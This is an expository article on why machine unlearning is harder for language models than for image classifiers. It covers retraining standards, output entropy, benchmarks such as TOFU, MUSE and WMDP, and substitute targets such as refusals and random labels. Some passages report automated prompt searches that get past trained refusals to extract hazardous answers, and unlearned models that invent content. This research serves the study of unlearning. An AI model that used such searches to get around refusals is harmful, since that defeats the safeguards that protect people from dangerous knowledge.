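# Why machine unlearning is harder for language models than for image classifiers

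## What does it mean for a model to forget, and what does each kind of model output?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. Demand for it began with privacy concerns. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a company's database does not change a model already trained on it. Since then, publishers have also wanted copyrighted text removed from models, and developers have wanted to remove false or dangerous content.

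Researchers developed most early unlearning methods on classifiers, which pick one label from a short list, usually for an image. From about 2022 they applied these methods to large language models, which write text, and found unlearning harder. A common explanation is that a language model has far more possible outputs than a classifier. How well this explains the difficulty depends on what forgetting means for each kind of model and how large the difference in outputs is.

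### The retrained model as the standard

The definition starts from a training set. One part of it is the forget set, the data whose influence is to go. The rest is the retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Training a model from the start on the retain set alone gives the retrained model, which Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, call the gold standard: ideally, an unlearning method returns a model whose behaviour matches the retrained model's on any input whatever. For language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the same idea in terms of probability distributions over output texts. If $p^*$ is the distribution of the retrained model and $D$ is some measure of the distance between two distributions, unlearning is the search for

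$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} D(p, p^*)$$

among the distributions that a given method can reach.

This standard is somewhat imprecise because there is no single retrained model. Training a neural network can produce different models depending on the random starting weights and the order of the data. In their image experiments, Zhao and colleagues handle this by retraining from the original model's weights and using the result as their reference. Two retrained models would still differ somewhat, so an unlearned model can only be expected to fall within that range of variation.

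The larger problem with full retraining is its expense, which is why other methods exist. Exact unlearning also guarantees that the forget set has no influence on the final model, but it aims to use less computation. The best-known scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, one slice at a time, saving a copy after every slice. To delete an example, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before the model trained on it and retrains only that shard's model from there. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that SISA can't help with a model whose training is already over. For language models, researchers mostly apply it to fine-tuning, the later stage in which a general model gets extra training for a particular task.

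Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model until its outputs are close to what retraining would have given. Most unlearning work on language models takes this approach. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the training loss on the forget set. Older methods use the curvature of the loss to estimate the retrained model in one step. Zhao and colleagues show that this estimate is exact for linear regression, but it requires the second derivatives of the loss, which often take too much computation for a large network.

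### Two examples: a cat and a mechanic

An image classifier that sorts pictures into ten kinds of animal might have to forget "cat". A language model might have to forget that a certain author's father was a mechanic, which it learned from its training text. This author is invented, as are those in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for studying unlearning under controlled conditions. Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, using preset attributes that included the parents' professions. They then trained existing language models further on these questions and answers. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model could have learned these facts only from the extra training. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved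 Exclusions* (2025) reproduces one of the benchmark's questions, which asks for the profession of Elvin Mammadov's father, a paramedic.

The cat example is a case of class forgetting, in which the forget set holds every example of one class. The retrained model never learns to answer "cat". Its output may still have a tenth slot labelled "cat", but every training picture has pushed the probability in that slot down. Sample forgetting removes scattered examples whose classes remain. Suppose one person withdraws forty photographs of a pet cat, and thousands of other cat pictures stay in the retain set. The retrained model still recognises cats, and it will very probably label the forty withdrawn photographs correctly, because it learned what cats look like from the others. Correct answers on the forget set are therefore a sign of failure in class forgetting but not in sample forgetting.

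Much of the early work on unlearning in deep networks dealt with forgetting a whole class, which is easier to check. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) observed in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* that existing studies mostly tried to make image classifiers forget a class such as "cats" or "ships".

Qiu and colleagues divide unlearning requests for language models into sample-level requests, which target particular stretches of text, and entity-level requests, which target everything about a person or book. In practice, researchers usually handle an entity-level request by assembling a set of texts about the entity and treating them as samples. The fact that the author's father is a mechanic fits neither level well. It is less than everything about the author, but more than one sentence, because it can turn up in answers to many questions and in many wordings.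 Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning*, present the main contrast between the two settings as being that a classifier's target is one of its output categories, while a language model has no output category that corresponds to a fact.

### One softmax and a chain of them

For a picture $x$, a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each of its $K$ labels. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

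$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has 10 labels, and the usual version of the larger ImageNet collection has 1,000. A classifier trained on either one produces a number for each label, so its entire output for a picture is a list short enough to read.

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its successor Llama 3 has about 128,000. At each step the model computes a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so a single step is itself a classification, only with far more labels. The chosen token then joins the text, and the model computes the next step from the longer text. A model that writes in this way is called autoregressive. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to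 a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\, P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

A classifier's training loss on a picture is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. A language model's training loss on a text is the sum of such terms, one for each token.

Because the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, a model that gives every token of a fifty-token passage a probability of 99% reproduces the passage word for word only about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$). Unlike a classifier's softmax output, the distribution over whole answers is also too large to list. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the number of possible sequences soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. With Llama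 3's vocabulary and the usual estimate of $10^{80}$ atoms, this happens at sixteen tokens. Researchers can therefore read the distribution only one token at a time, along whichever sequence they choose to follow.

### How many outputs are there?

The two kinds of output can be compared in bits. A choice among $n$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 n$ bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one option. One label out of 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, and one out of 1,000 carries at most 10. One token out of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so an answer of 50 tokens carries at most about 850, which corresponds to around $10^{255}$ possible strings.

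The usual comparison relies on this count, which overstates the matter badly because it treats every string as equally likely, when almost all of them are gibberish that no trained model would write. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that long outputs from a language model almost always belong to a "typical set", and that this set is a vanishing fraction even of the grammatical strings of the same length. The second result assumes little more than that the model favours some sentences over others.

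A fairer count uses entropy, the average information in an output, measured in bits or nats, given the outputs' actual probabilities. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert entropy back into a number of options. If outputs of length $N$ have entropy $H$ in nats, the effective number of outputs is $e^{H}$, and the effective number of choices at each step, which they call the branching factor, is $e^{H/N}$. A model that gives two tokens probability 1/2 each at every step has a branching factor of 2, however large its vocabulary.

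*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to measure the average surprisal per token in 925 stories by amateur writers. The result was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens. This is an upper bound on the entropy of such stories, since a better model would predict them more accurately. More context also lowers the figure. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that for web text it keeps falling as context grows to about ten thousand characters, and estimated the remaining entropy at under half a bit per character. For one of the models in that paper, whose tokens average 4.79 characters, that is less than 2.4 bits per token.

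Chatbots' outputs are even narrower. Yang and colleagues report that alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, can cut the branching factor at the start of an answer from 12 to 1.2. On science and mathematics exam questions, they measured branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35 across six models. These last figures are somewhat low because the sampling settings favoured likely tokens and excluded the least likely ones. The extreme case is text a model has memorised. Mudireddy and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.11 bits per token for Llama 3.1 8B on an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*.

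Multiplied out to fifty tokens, the figures compare as follows.

| Output | Bits |
|---|---|
| One label out of 10 | at most 3.3 |
| One label out of 1,000 | at most 10 |
| 50 tokens, all 128,000 equally likely at each step | about 850 |
| 50 tokens of amateur fiction (Zhong and colleagues) | about 185 |
| 50 tokens of web text after long context (Scheibner and colleagues) | under 120 |
| 50 tokens of exam answers (Yang and colleagues) | 15 to 22 |
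| 50 tokens of a memorised book (Mudireddy and colleagues) | about 5.5 |

The drop from 850 bits to 185 reduces the number of strings from $10^{255}$ to about $10^{56}$, which is still enormous. But the last row matters most for unlearning, because many people want memorised text removed, and the model's output there is about as predictable as a label. The classifier's count shrinks too. If it gives 99% to "cat" and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine animals, its output carries 0.11 bits, the same as one token of *Alice*.

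The raw count of possible outputs still matters, because entropy describes what a model writes before unlearning. When an unlearning method lowers the probability of a language model's usual answer, the probability of other strings rises, and these can include strings the model hardly ever wrote before. In the classifier, the probability can move to only nine other labels.

### The argument of Yao, Xu and Liu

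In 2022, Jang and colleagues contrasted the tens of classes in image classification with the sequences of tokens that a language model outputs, where each token comes from a list of about 50,000. They did not argue that this difference in size makes the goal of unlearning unclear. The introduction to *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) first stated the whole comparison clearly, giving three reasons why unlearning is harder for language models than for classifiers.

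1. The output space is much larger, and the target is poorly defined. In classification, success means that certain samples do or do not land in certain classes. When the output is natural language, it is much less clear which behaviour would count as having forgotten.
2. Language models are so big that any expensive method is out of the question.
3. The training data is massive and often inaccessible. Researchers therefore have less to work from, and because they cannot afford to retrain, they also lack the retrained model that would show them the right answer.

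Only the first of these is about outputs. An image classifier with hundreds of billions of parameters and a secret training set would face the second and third in full, however many labels it had. The training data also adds difficulty, according to *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), because the text is unstructured and its contents are interwoven. Newton's laws, for example, appear in countless documents.

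In TOFU, by contrast, the extra training data is public and small, so anyone can produce the retrained model by repeating that stage without the forget set. Yet Maini and colleagues found that none of the four methods they tried made the model forget effectively. Cost and secrecy therefore can't be the whole explanation, though this result alone doesn't show that the outputs explain the rest.

Yao and colleagues also make this argument, but they say outright that they are not trying to match the retrained model. They want the response to an undesirable prompt to be as far as possible from the undesirable response, even if it is nonsense. Later writers have mostly repeated the conclusion without this context. For example, *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) attributes the greater difficulty to the larger output space.

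Their first reason also combines two separate claims, that the output space is large and that the correct output after forgetting is unclear. Either can be true without the other. A classifier with 128,000 labels would have a large output space but a clear target. A language model that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the author's father was a mechanic has two possible outputs, and it is still not obvious which it should give after forgetting. If the model can answer freely, it might name another trade, say it doesn't know or produce an empty line. None of these answers contains the word "mechanic", but neither does "he repaired cars for a living", which reveals the fact.

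## What should a model answer once it has forgotten?

After unlearning, a classifier should give the answers it would give if it had been retrained without the forgotten data. A ten-class classifier retrained without any cats sorts cat pictures into the nine remaining classes and probably labels many of them as dogs. If the retraining leaves out only forty photographs of one pet cat, the model should recognise the cat in those photographs about as well as it recognises any cat it has never seen.

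In *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, Di, Zhu and colleagues (2024) retrained classifiers after removing either a whole class or a random tenth of the training examples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 labels, the model retrained without a random tenth correctly labelled 70.53% of the removed pictures and 70.51% of a separate test set. The two figures are close because the removed pictures were as new to this model as the test pictures. The paper's other experiments mostly follow the same pattern.

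| Forget set | Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | Its accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture of one class in CIFAR-10 | 0% | 94.5% (remaining classes only) |
| A random tenth of CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| A random tenth of CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| All photographs of 82 people, in a task of spotting smiles | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| One of the five kinds of thing that make up a broader category | 86.7% | 81.2% |
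| A random tenth of a set of newsgroup messages | 92.6% | 85.2% |

The newsgroup messages fit least well, perhaps because many of the removed messages quote others that stayed in the training data. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Forget Vectors at Play*, also found nearly equal accuracies on CIFAR-10 (94.5% and 94.2%). They suggest that the retained pictures already represent the removed ones well enough.

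Success in classification is as clear-cut as Yao and colleagues described it only in class forgetting. In sample forgetting, no single label counts as a failure, and the target is an error rate. The CIFAR-100 model correctly labels 99.98% of the pictures it trained on, so unlearning should raise its error rate on the forget set from almost zero to about 29%, the retrained model's rate. Nobody can tell which pictures should make up that 29% without retraining. Di and colleagues score methods both on closeness to the retrained model and on "complete" unlearning, which rewards as many errors as possible on the forget set while accuracy elsewhere holds up. When tuned for complete unlearning, one version of their own method mislabelled 64% of the removed CIFAR-100 pictures, more than twice the retrained model's share. So people can disagree about the target even when the output is one label out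 of a hundred.

### Four answers about the mechanic

Suppose a language model used to say that the invented author's father was a mechanic. When asked about the father's job after unlearning, it could give the retrained model's answer, refuse, invent another trade or produce meaningless text.

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examines how a retrained model answers questions from TOFU. One question is about the parents of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed. The retrained model answered that the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 74% of the model's answers on the forget set as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements.

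The retrained model's answers also scored 0.41 on ROUGE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of the true answer's wording appears in the model's answer. This overlap need not come from knowledge, since Maini and colleagues measured 0.36 for Llama 2 before it was trained on any of the invented authors, presumably because answers tend to repeat the author's name and the words of the question.

A retrained model would therefore probably name some trade confidently. It would sometimes name the right one, since many fathers are mechanics. The correct probability for "mechanic" after forgetting is therefore low but not zero.

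This tendency to invent answers comes partly from the training data. Every question in TOFU has a definite answer, so a model trained on the remaining authors learns to state a fact each time. A chatbot trained to admit when it doesn't know about a person might still do so after retraining. The retrained model's answer therefore depends on the rest of its training, and a refusal may or may not match it.

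Several recent papers nevertheless treat refusal as the goal. *REDaCT* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning. It sorts answers into coherent refusals, hallucinations and collapse, and treats only the refusals as the desired result. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also counts a refusal on TOFU as success. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, calls the goal "honest ignorance".

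Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, make the fullest case that a model should admit ignorance. They count it as dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, makes up a substitute, or admits ignorance once and then stops admitting it when someone rephrases the question. By this definition, TOFU's own retrained model would fail on most of the forget set.

Saying "I don't know" is also weak evidence that a model has forgotten. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse often did so, yet kept much of its ability to pick the right answers to multiple-choice questions on the same subject. Models unlearned by gradient ascent chose "I don't know" very often when the researchers added it as an extra option. The rate fell towards chance when the researchers shuffled the options, so the models had been choosing by position in the list.

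A plausible invention reads best but can do the most damage. Yao and colleagues object to an earlier method for forgetting the Harry Potter books because it could leave a model describing Harry Potter as an actor, writer or director. Yuan and colleagues worry that people may believe and repeat invented details about a real person, who may then have to publish the true ones to correct them. The danger is more direct in medicine. When Gu and colleagues asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe heart risks, one model that had unlearned the subject made up a description of the drug.

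Yao and colleagues accept meaningless output after unlearning. They ran gradient ascent on harmful questions until the model answered them with only blank space. *BLADE* (2026) defends such output, arguing that a wrong answer may mislead a user, while an obviously empty one signals missing knowledge and the developer can replace it with a standard "I don't know". This defence assumes that the rest of the model still works. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows a model that repeats the word "always" in reply to questions from the forget set, questions from the retain set and questions about general facts. That model has broken down, so its failure to answer questions from the forget set is weak evidence of successful unlearning.

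### Privacy, copyright and dangerous knowledge

Which of these answers is acceptable depends on why someone wants the data removed. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists three things a data owner may expect: the model should not reproduce the text, it should not be able to answer questions about it, and nobody should be able to detect that the model was trained on it. The paper's example for the third is a diagnostic model that has unlearned a patient's records. Anyone who can tell that the records were in the training data can connect the patient with the disease.

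An outsider can often tell whether a model was trained on a text by measuring the model's loss on it, which is unusually low for training data. Unlearning that pushes the loss far above its level on comparable new text also reveals that the model was trained on the text. Answering the question about the mechanic with an empty line has the same effect if the model talks fluently about every other author.

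A refusal can also reveal what was deleted. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reconstructed questions about a forgotten TOFU author, using a program that recognises refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry". A refusal hides the deletion only if the model also refuses to answer questions about people who were never in its training data. For privacy, the answer that reveals the least is the one given by a model retrained without the deleted data. An invented answer chosen by the developer can reveal almost as little, but both kinds of answer may spread a falsehood about a real person.

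Matching the retrained model does not guarantee that the fact disappears either. If an interview in the retain set mentions the father's garage, the retrained model may still answer "mechanic", just as a retrained image classifier still recognises the cats in the forty withdrawn photos. Maini and colleagues expect people to use the right to be forgotten mainly for documents that are rare in the training data. They ask what it would mean for a model to forget a former president or a pop star.

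The main worry with copyright is usually copying, and any of the four answers prevents that, but they differ in how much other knowledge they remove. A model retrained without the Harry Potter books would still know who Harry Potter is from reviews and encyclopaedias, which developers don't have to remove. Answering "Who is Harry Potter?" with a refusal, a blank or an invention therefore takes away more than the rights holder could reasonably ask for, and an invention also misinforms the reader.

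For dangerous knowledge, matching a retrained model can be too weak a standard. If the forget set includes some papers on making viruses more infectious, a model retrained without them may still work out the method from other papers. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge, whereas data protection law may require removal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want harmful knowledge removed too, because attackers can find prompts that get past a trained refusal.

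Meaningless text is an acceptable answer when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues took two hazardous questions that a model refused to answer and ran an automated search for wording that would extract the answers. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. A made-up answer that misled an attacker would also mislead a nurse who asked about the same substance.

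### The dispute over the standard

Ren et al., Maini et al. and Lee et al. all use the retrained model as the standard. This standard is appealing because the forget set never influenced the retrained model, so a model that behaves the same way reveals nothing about that set.

Yao and colleagues require only that the model's answer differ from the unwanted one. They consider a developer with little money who has examples of bad answers but none of good ones, so the data doesn't show what the model should say instead. They argue that stopping bad answers comes first because one harmful answer can lose more trust than hundreds of good answers gained. They also hold that no answer is better than an incorrect one. Maini and colleagues classify such work separately, as behaviour-level unlearning, and connect it with alignment rather than the right to be forgotten. Qiu and colleagues settle for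 a goal between the two. Because full retraining is generally infeasible for large language models, they ask that the model no longer memorise the forget set and that it keep everything else.

When a classifier has to forget the whole class "cat", the rival standards nearly agree. The only difference is that the retrained model would call a cat a dog more often than a truck, while the rule of Yao and colleagues treats both labels as equally good. The standards disagree more when the classifier has to forget only the forty photographs. The retrained model still labels most of these "cat". Under a rule that the new output must differ from the old one, the model would call them dogs or frogs while recognising every other cat, and these errors would reveal which photographs had been withdrawn. Yao and colleagues did not propose their rule for classifiers, but a similar fault appears in language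 models.

If a language model used to answer "yes" when asked whether the author's father was a mechanic, the answer furthest from that is "no". But "no" is false, and a model that got every such question wrong would reveal all the right answers to anyone who noticed. Yao and colleagues prefer silence to falsehood, so they would presumably choose an empty line, which avoids the false answer but shows that somebody has tampered with how the model responds to that question. For open questions, their rule also needs a measure of meaning, to catch replies such as "he repaired cars for a living".

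The retrained standard has a problem too, because it can require the model to reproduce a mistake. If the retrained model would have wrongly called the father a baker, a perfect unlearning method makes the original model do the same.

Much of the disagreement about what a model should answer after unlearning comes from differences in purpose. Someone who exercises a right to erasure wants the data to have no further effect, so the natural comparison is a model retrained without it. That comparison doesn't help when the goal is to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for hurting people, because the retrained model might still give them.

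Yuan and colleagues also object that nobody can predict how the ideal retrained model would behave. Two of their reasons, the cost of retraining and the difficulty of finding every relevant passage in a huge training set, are unrelated to the model's outputs. Classifiers have a milder form of this problem, since nobody knows in advance which 29% of the removed pictures a retrained model will get wrong.

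Their remaining reason, which Yao and colleagues also gave, is that behaviour in natural language is harder to define, and here the outputs do matter. An ordinary classifier has to return one of its labels, so it can't refuse or babble, and calling a cat a dog is seldom a serious falsehood. A language model can refuse, babble or state a serious falsehood, and even the retrained model may give an answer that nobody wants. People then have reason to reject the retrained model as the standard even when they are able to compute it.

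### How benchmarks supply a target

TOFU produces the retrained model by repeating the extra training without the forget set. This works only if the underlying model knows nothing about the invented authors beforehand, and the first attempt at inventing them raised doubts about that. When GPT-4 wrote 50 biographies freely, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". Maini and colleagues feared that these patterns would carry over knowledge from earlier training, so they preset the authors' attributes and also drew title words from a list of real books.

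Two retrained models can give different probabilities to the same answer, so for each question the researchers compute the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to several false answers and the probability it gives to a reworded true one. For example, an author named Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and one false answer gives the genre as romance. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios have the same distribution as in the retrained model. The goal is to match the retrained model's pattern across many questions, so no particular reply about the mechanic counts as correct. The benchmark also includes questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts, to detect damage to other knowledge. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

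MUSE applies the same idea to real text. It uses BBC news articles published after August 2023 with Llama 2, which Meta had released before then. For the Harry Potter books, it uses a model not previously trained on them. The books form the forget set, and articles from a fan-written encyclopaedia about the series form the retain set, so the model has to forget the novels but keep much of the knowledge about their world.

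Besides the three expectations of data owners, the benchmark covers three held by the companies that run models. The model should stay useful, and unlearning should work for large forget sets and successive requests. The target is again the retrained model's score. On questions about the removed text, that model's answers overlap with the correct ones by 33.1 points out of 100 for the news and 28.9 for the books, so a method that scores zero, as several did, has fallen below the target.

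WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has no retrained model. Li and colleagues had experts write about 4,000 four-option questions on biological, chemical and computer security. To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, they limited the questions to knowledge that precedes, neighbours or forms part of the truly dangerous kind, and removed any that specialists considered too sensitive. The forget set contains scientific papers and computer documents on these subjects, not the questions themselves, so a method has to remove a whole field of knowledge using limited examples. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this arrangement, with Wikipedia text as the retain set.

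The target on WMDP is 25%, the score expected from guessing. A score far below that would be a bad sign, because a model has to identify the right option to avoid it so reliably. The target is clear because the test is multiple-choice. The researchers check which of the letters A, B, C and D gets the highest score, which turns the language model into a classifier with four labels. A good result therefore doesn't show what the model would write if it could answer freely. Gu and colleagues tested nine methods and rated RMU the best overall at removing this knowledge while keeping the model useful, but in free answers, models treated with RMU still made up content about what they had forgotten.

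## What can take the place of a wrong label?

When an unlearning method lowers the probability of a classifier's usual answer, the developer can decide which answers gain by supplying a different label. Each example in the forget set gets a wrong label at random, and the model then trains a little further on these examples and on correctly labelled ones from the retain set. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the loss for this random relabelling as

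$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f} \ell(f_\theta(x), \tilde y) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, $\ell$ the usual training loss and $\lambda$ the weight on keeping other knowledge. The new label $\tilde y$ has an equal chance of being any of the $K-1$ labels other than the true one.

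If a classifier has ten animal classes, random relabeling gives a cat picture one of the nine other labels, each with probability 1/9. The new label may not fit the picture at all, but it is always a valid output for the classifier. If the developer draws new labels on every pass through the data, the average loss on cat pictures is the cross-entropy against a uniform distribution over the nine other labels. This loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 1/9 to each of them and 0 to "cat".

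This minimum differs from the result of retraining, since a model retrained without cats would favour "dog". The difference is larger in sample forgetting, because random relabelling always excludes the correct label, which the retrained model usually gives. The developer therefore has to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

Random relabelling isn't an especially strong method even for classifiers. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on five datasets and two kinds of network, and found that random relabelling did not consistently beat the others. It can also leave a lot of information about the removed class in the network. Habbati and colleagues removed one class at a time from CIFAR-10 and then tried to recover that class from the network's internal representations. Their recovery rate was about 52 percentage points higher than for a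 retrained model. Still, the developer of a classifier always knows what a suitable wrong answer looks like.

Suppose a language model has to forget the sentence "Her father was a mechanic". If the developer replaces "mechanic" with a token drawn uniformly at random from Llama 3's vocabulary, the replacement will usually be a word fragment, a scrap of computer code or a character from another script. Replacing the whole answer with another answer would avoid this, but nobody has a list of all possible answers to draw from.

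Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) met both situations in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, which tested how well a model copes with a series of deletion requests. For multiple-choice science questions, they replaced the correct option with a random one from the options listed. They did the same for a task in which the model sorts users' requests into 150 categories. They could not use random labels for TOFU, where the model answers in its own words, so they wrote 34 polite refusals and assigned them to the questions at random.

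### Unrelated text

The closest translation of random relabelling into free text comes from Yao and colleagues. They collect a pool of ordinary responses, $Y_{\mathrm{rdn}}$, and train the model to give these in reply to the prompts in the forget set. The random-mismatch loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rdn}} = \sum_{x \in D_f} \frac{1}{|Y_{\mathrm{rdn}}|} \sum_{y \in Y_{\mathrm{rdn}}} L(x, y; \theta)$$

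where $L(x, y; \theta)$ is the sum of the token losses on response $y$ after prompt $x$. A model asked about the author's father might learn to reply with a sentence about the population of China. The wrong label is now a whole sentence, grammatical because it comes from real responses, but it doesn't answer the question.

Yao and colleagues add this loss to gradient ascent on the unwanted answers, along with a third term that keeps the model's token probabilities on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. They had found gradient ascent alone hard to control. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, it raised the loss on harmful answers above 60 within about 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches the model stopped giving them, but its replies to ordinary questions had also turned into nonsense.

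In the main experiment, the forget set consisted of harmful questions and answers, and the pool of ordinary responses came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The researchers tested each model on 200 harmful prompts from the forget set and used a moderation model to flag harmful replies. They also measured diversity, the share of tokens in a reply that are distinct, which is close to zero when a reply repeats one character. A reward model scored the quality of answers to 200 ordinary questions, with higher scores for better answers.

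| Model | Training | Harmful replies | Diversity | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 47% | 0.787 | −3.60 |
| | Gradient ascent | 1% | 0.118 | −3.84 |
| | With mismatch | 6% | 0.832 | −2.98 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% | 0.823 | −3.61 |
| | Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 0.206 | −3.28 |
| | With mismatch | 3% | 0.275 | −2.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 54% | 0.355 | −3.34 |
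| | Gradient ascent | 2% | 0.953 | −4.25 |
| | With mismatch | 1% | 0.240 | −3.44 |

On OPT-1.3B the mismatch loss worked as intended. Gradient ascent alone left the model repeating itself, and adding unrelated sentences restored diversity to its original level, though the model also gave a few more harmful replies. On OPT-2.7B the loss made little difference, and on Llama 2 adding the loss lowered diversity from 0.953 to 0.240. That drop is weak evidence that the text got worse, because a string of unrelated symbols would also score highly, and the original model's sensible replies scored only 0.355. But the Llama 2 figures don't show the improvement seen on OPT-1.3B either.

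In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues made the same three models forget the first Harry Potter book. Diversity was 0.007 on every model, with or without the mismatch loss, because the models mostly repeated a single character. Training a model on proper sentences evidently doesn't guarantee that it will write any if it is also being trained with gradient ascent.

The benefit was more consistent on ordinary questions, where the quality score rose on all three models. Yao and colleagues suggest that training on grammatical sentences, even irrelevant ones, helps the model keep its ability to write them. However, on OPT-2.7B and Llama 2, the answers to ordinary questions also moved further from the original model's answers.

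Even if the mismatch loss worked perfectly, the content of the new replies would depend on which responses the developer put in the pool.

### Refusals

A refusal suits almost any question, so it isn't irrelevant the way a mismatched sentence is. Gao and colleagues train the model on the refusal as the correct answer, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Other researchers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the refusal to the original answer.

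Gao and colleagues got good results on TOFU. After the first deletion request, the share of correct answers about the removed authors fell from 85% to 12.5%. After the third request it was 15.5%, and accuracy on the retained authors had dropped by less than a percentage point. But refusal training is only part of their system. They put the changes in a small add-on and left the model's original weights unchanged. A separate detector estimates how closely each question resembles the deleted data, and this determines how strongly the system applies the add-on. The original weights still contain the knowledge, so the system works more like a filter than a model that has forgotten.

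The same system did less well where random labels were available. On the task with 150 categories, it still classified 41% of the deleted examples correctly after the third request. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison between random labels and refusals, but having wrong labels available did not make forgetting easy.

Without a detector, refusal training can do very little. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse 100 questions about Harry Potter, then tested it on other questions about the books. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 out of 100, while its score on unrelated questions dropped from 84.3 to 75.3. A second model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP rose from 63.7% to 64.8% after refusal training.

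Part of the reason is that refusal training raises the probability that a reply opens with words like "I'm not sure", but its loss has no term for what should follow "Her father was a". Training therefore hasn't directly lowered the probability of "mechanic" in a reply that reaches those words. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP also bypasses the refusal, because the model doesn't write a sentence.

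Refusal training therefore specifies the wording of a reply but not what the model should believe about the father's job. The refusals also may not last. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) cites earlier evidence that further training on ordinary data can undo them.

### A flat distribution

Another approach is to make the model maximally unsure. For a token position with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_{|V|}$ over a vocabulary $V$, the entropy

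$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{|V|} p_i \log p_i$$

is greatest when every token has the same probability, $1/|V|$. This target requires no choice of substitute, because it treats all possible outputs alike.

In a classifier with ten labels, the flat distribution gives each label 10%. The classifier still returns an animal, and a program can treat the even split as "don't know". In Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, each token would get about 0.003%. Sampling from that distribution produces gibberish, with 15 bits of randomness per token against the 3.7 bits measured for amateur fiction. A language model is normally uncertain among far fewer tokens. If it hasn't learned the father's job, it may split the probability between words like "teacher", "baker" and "doctor", but it still gives nearly all the probability to nouns and adjectives.

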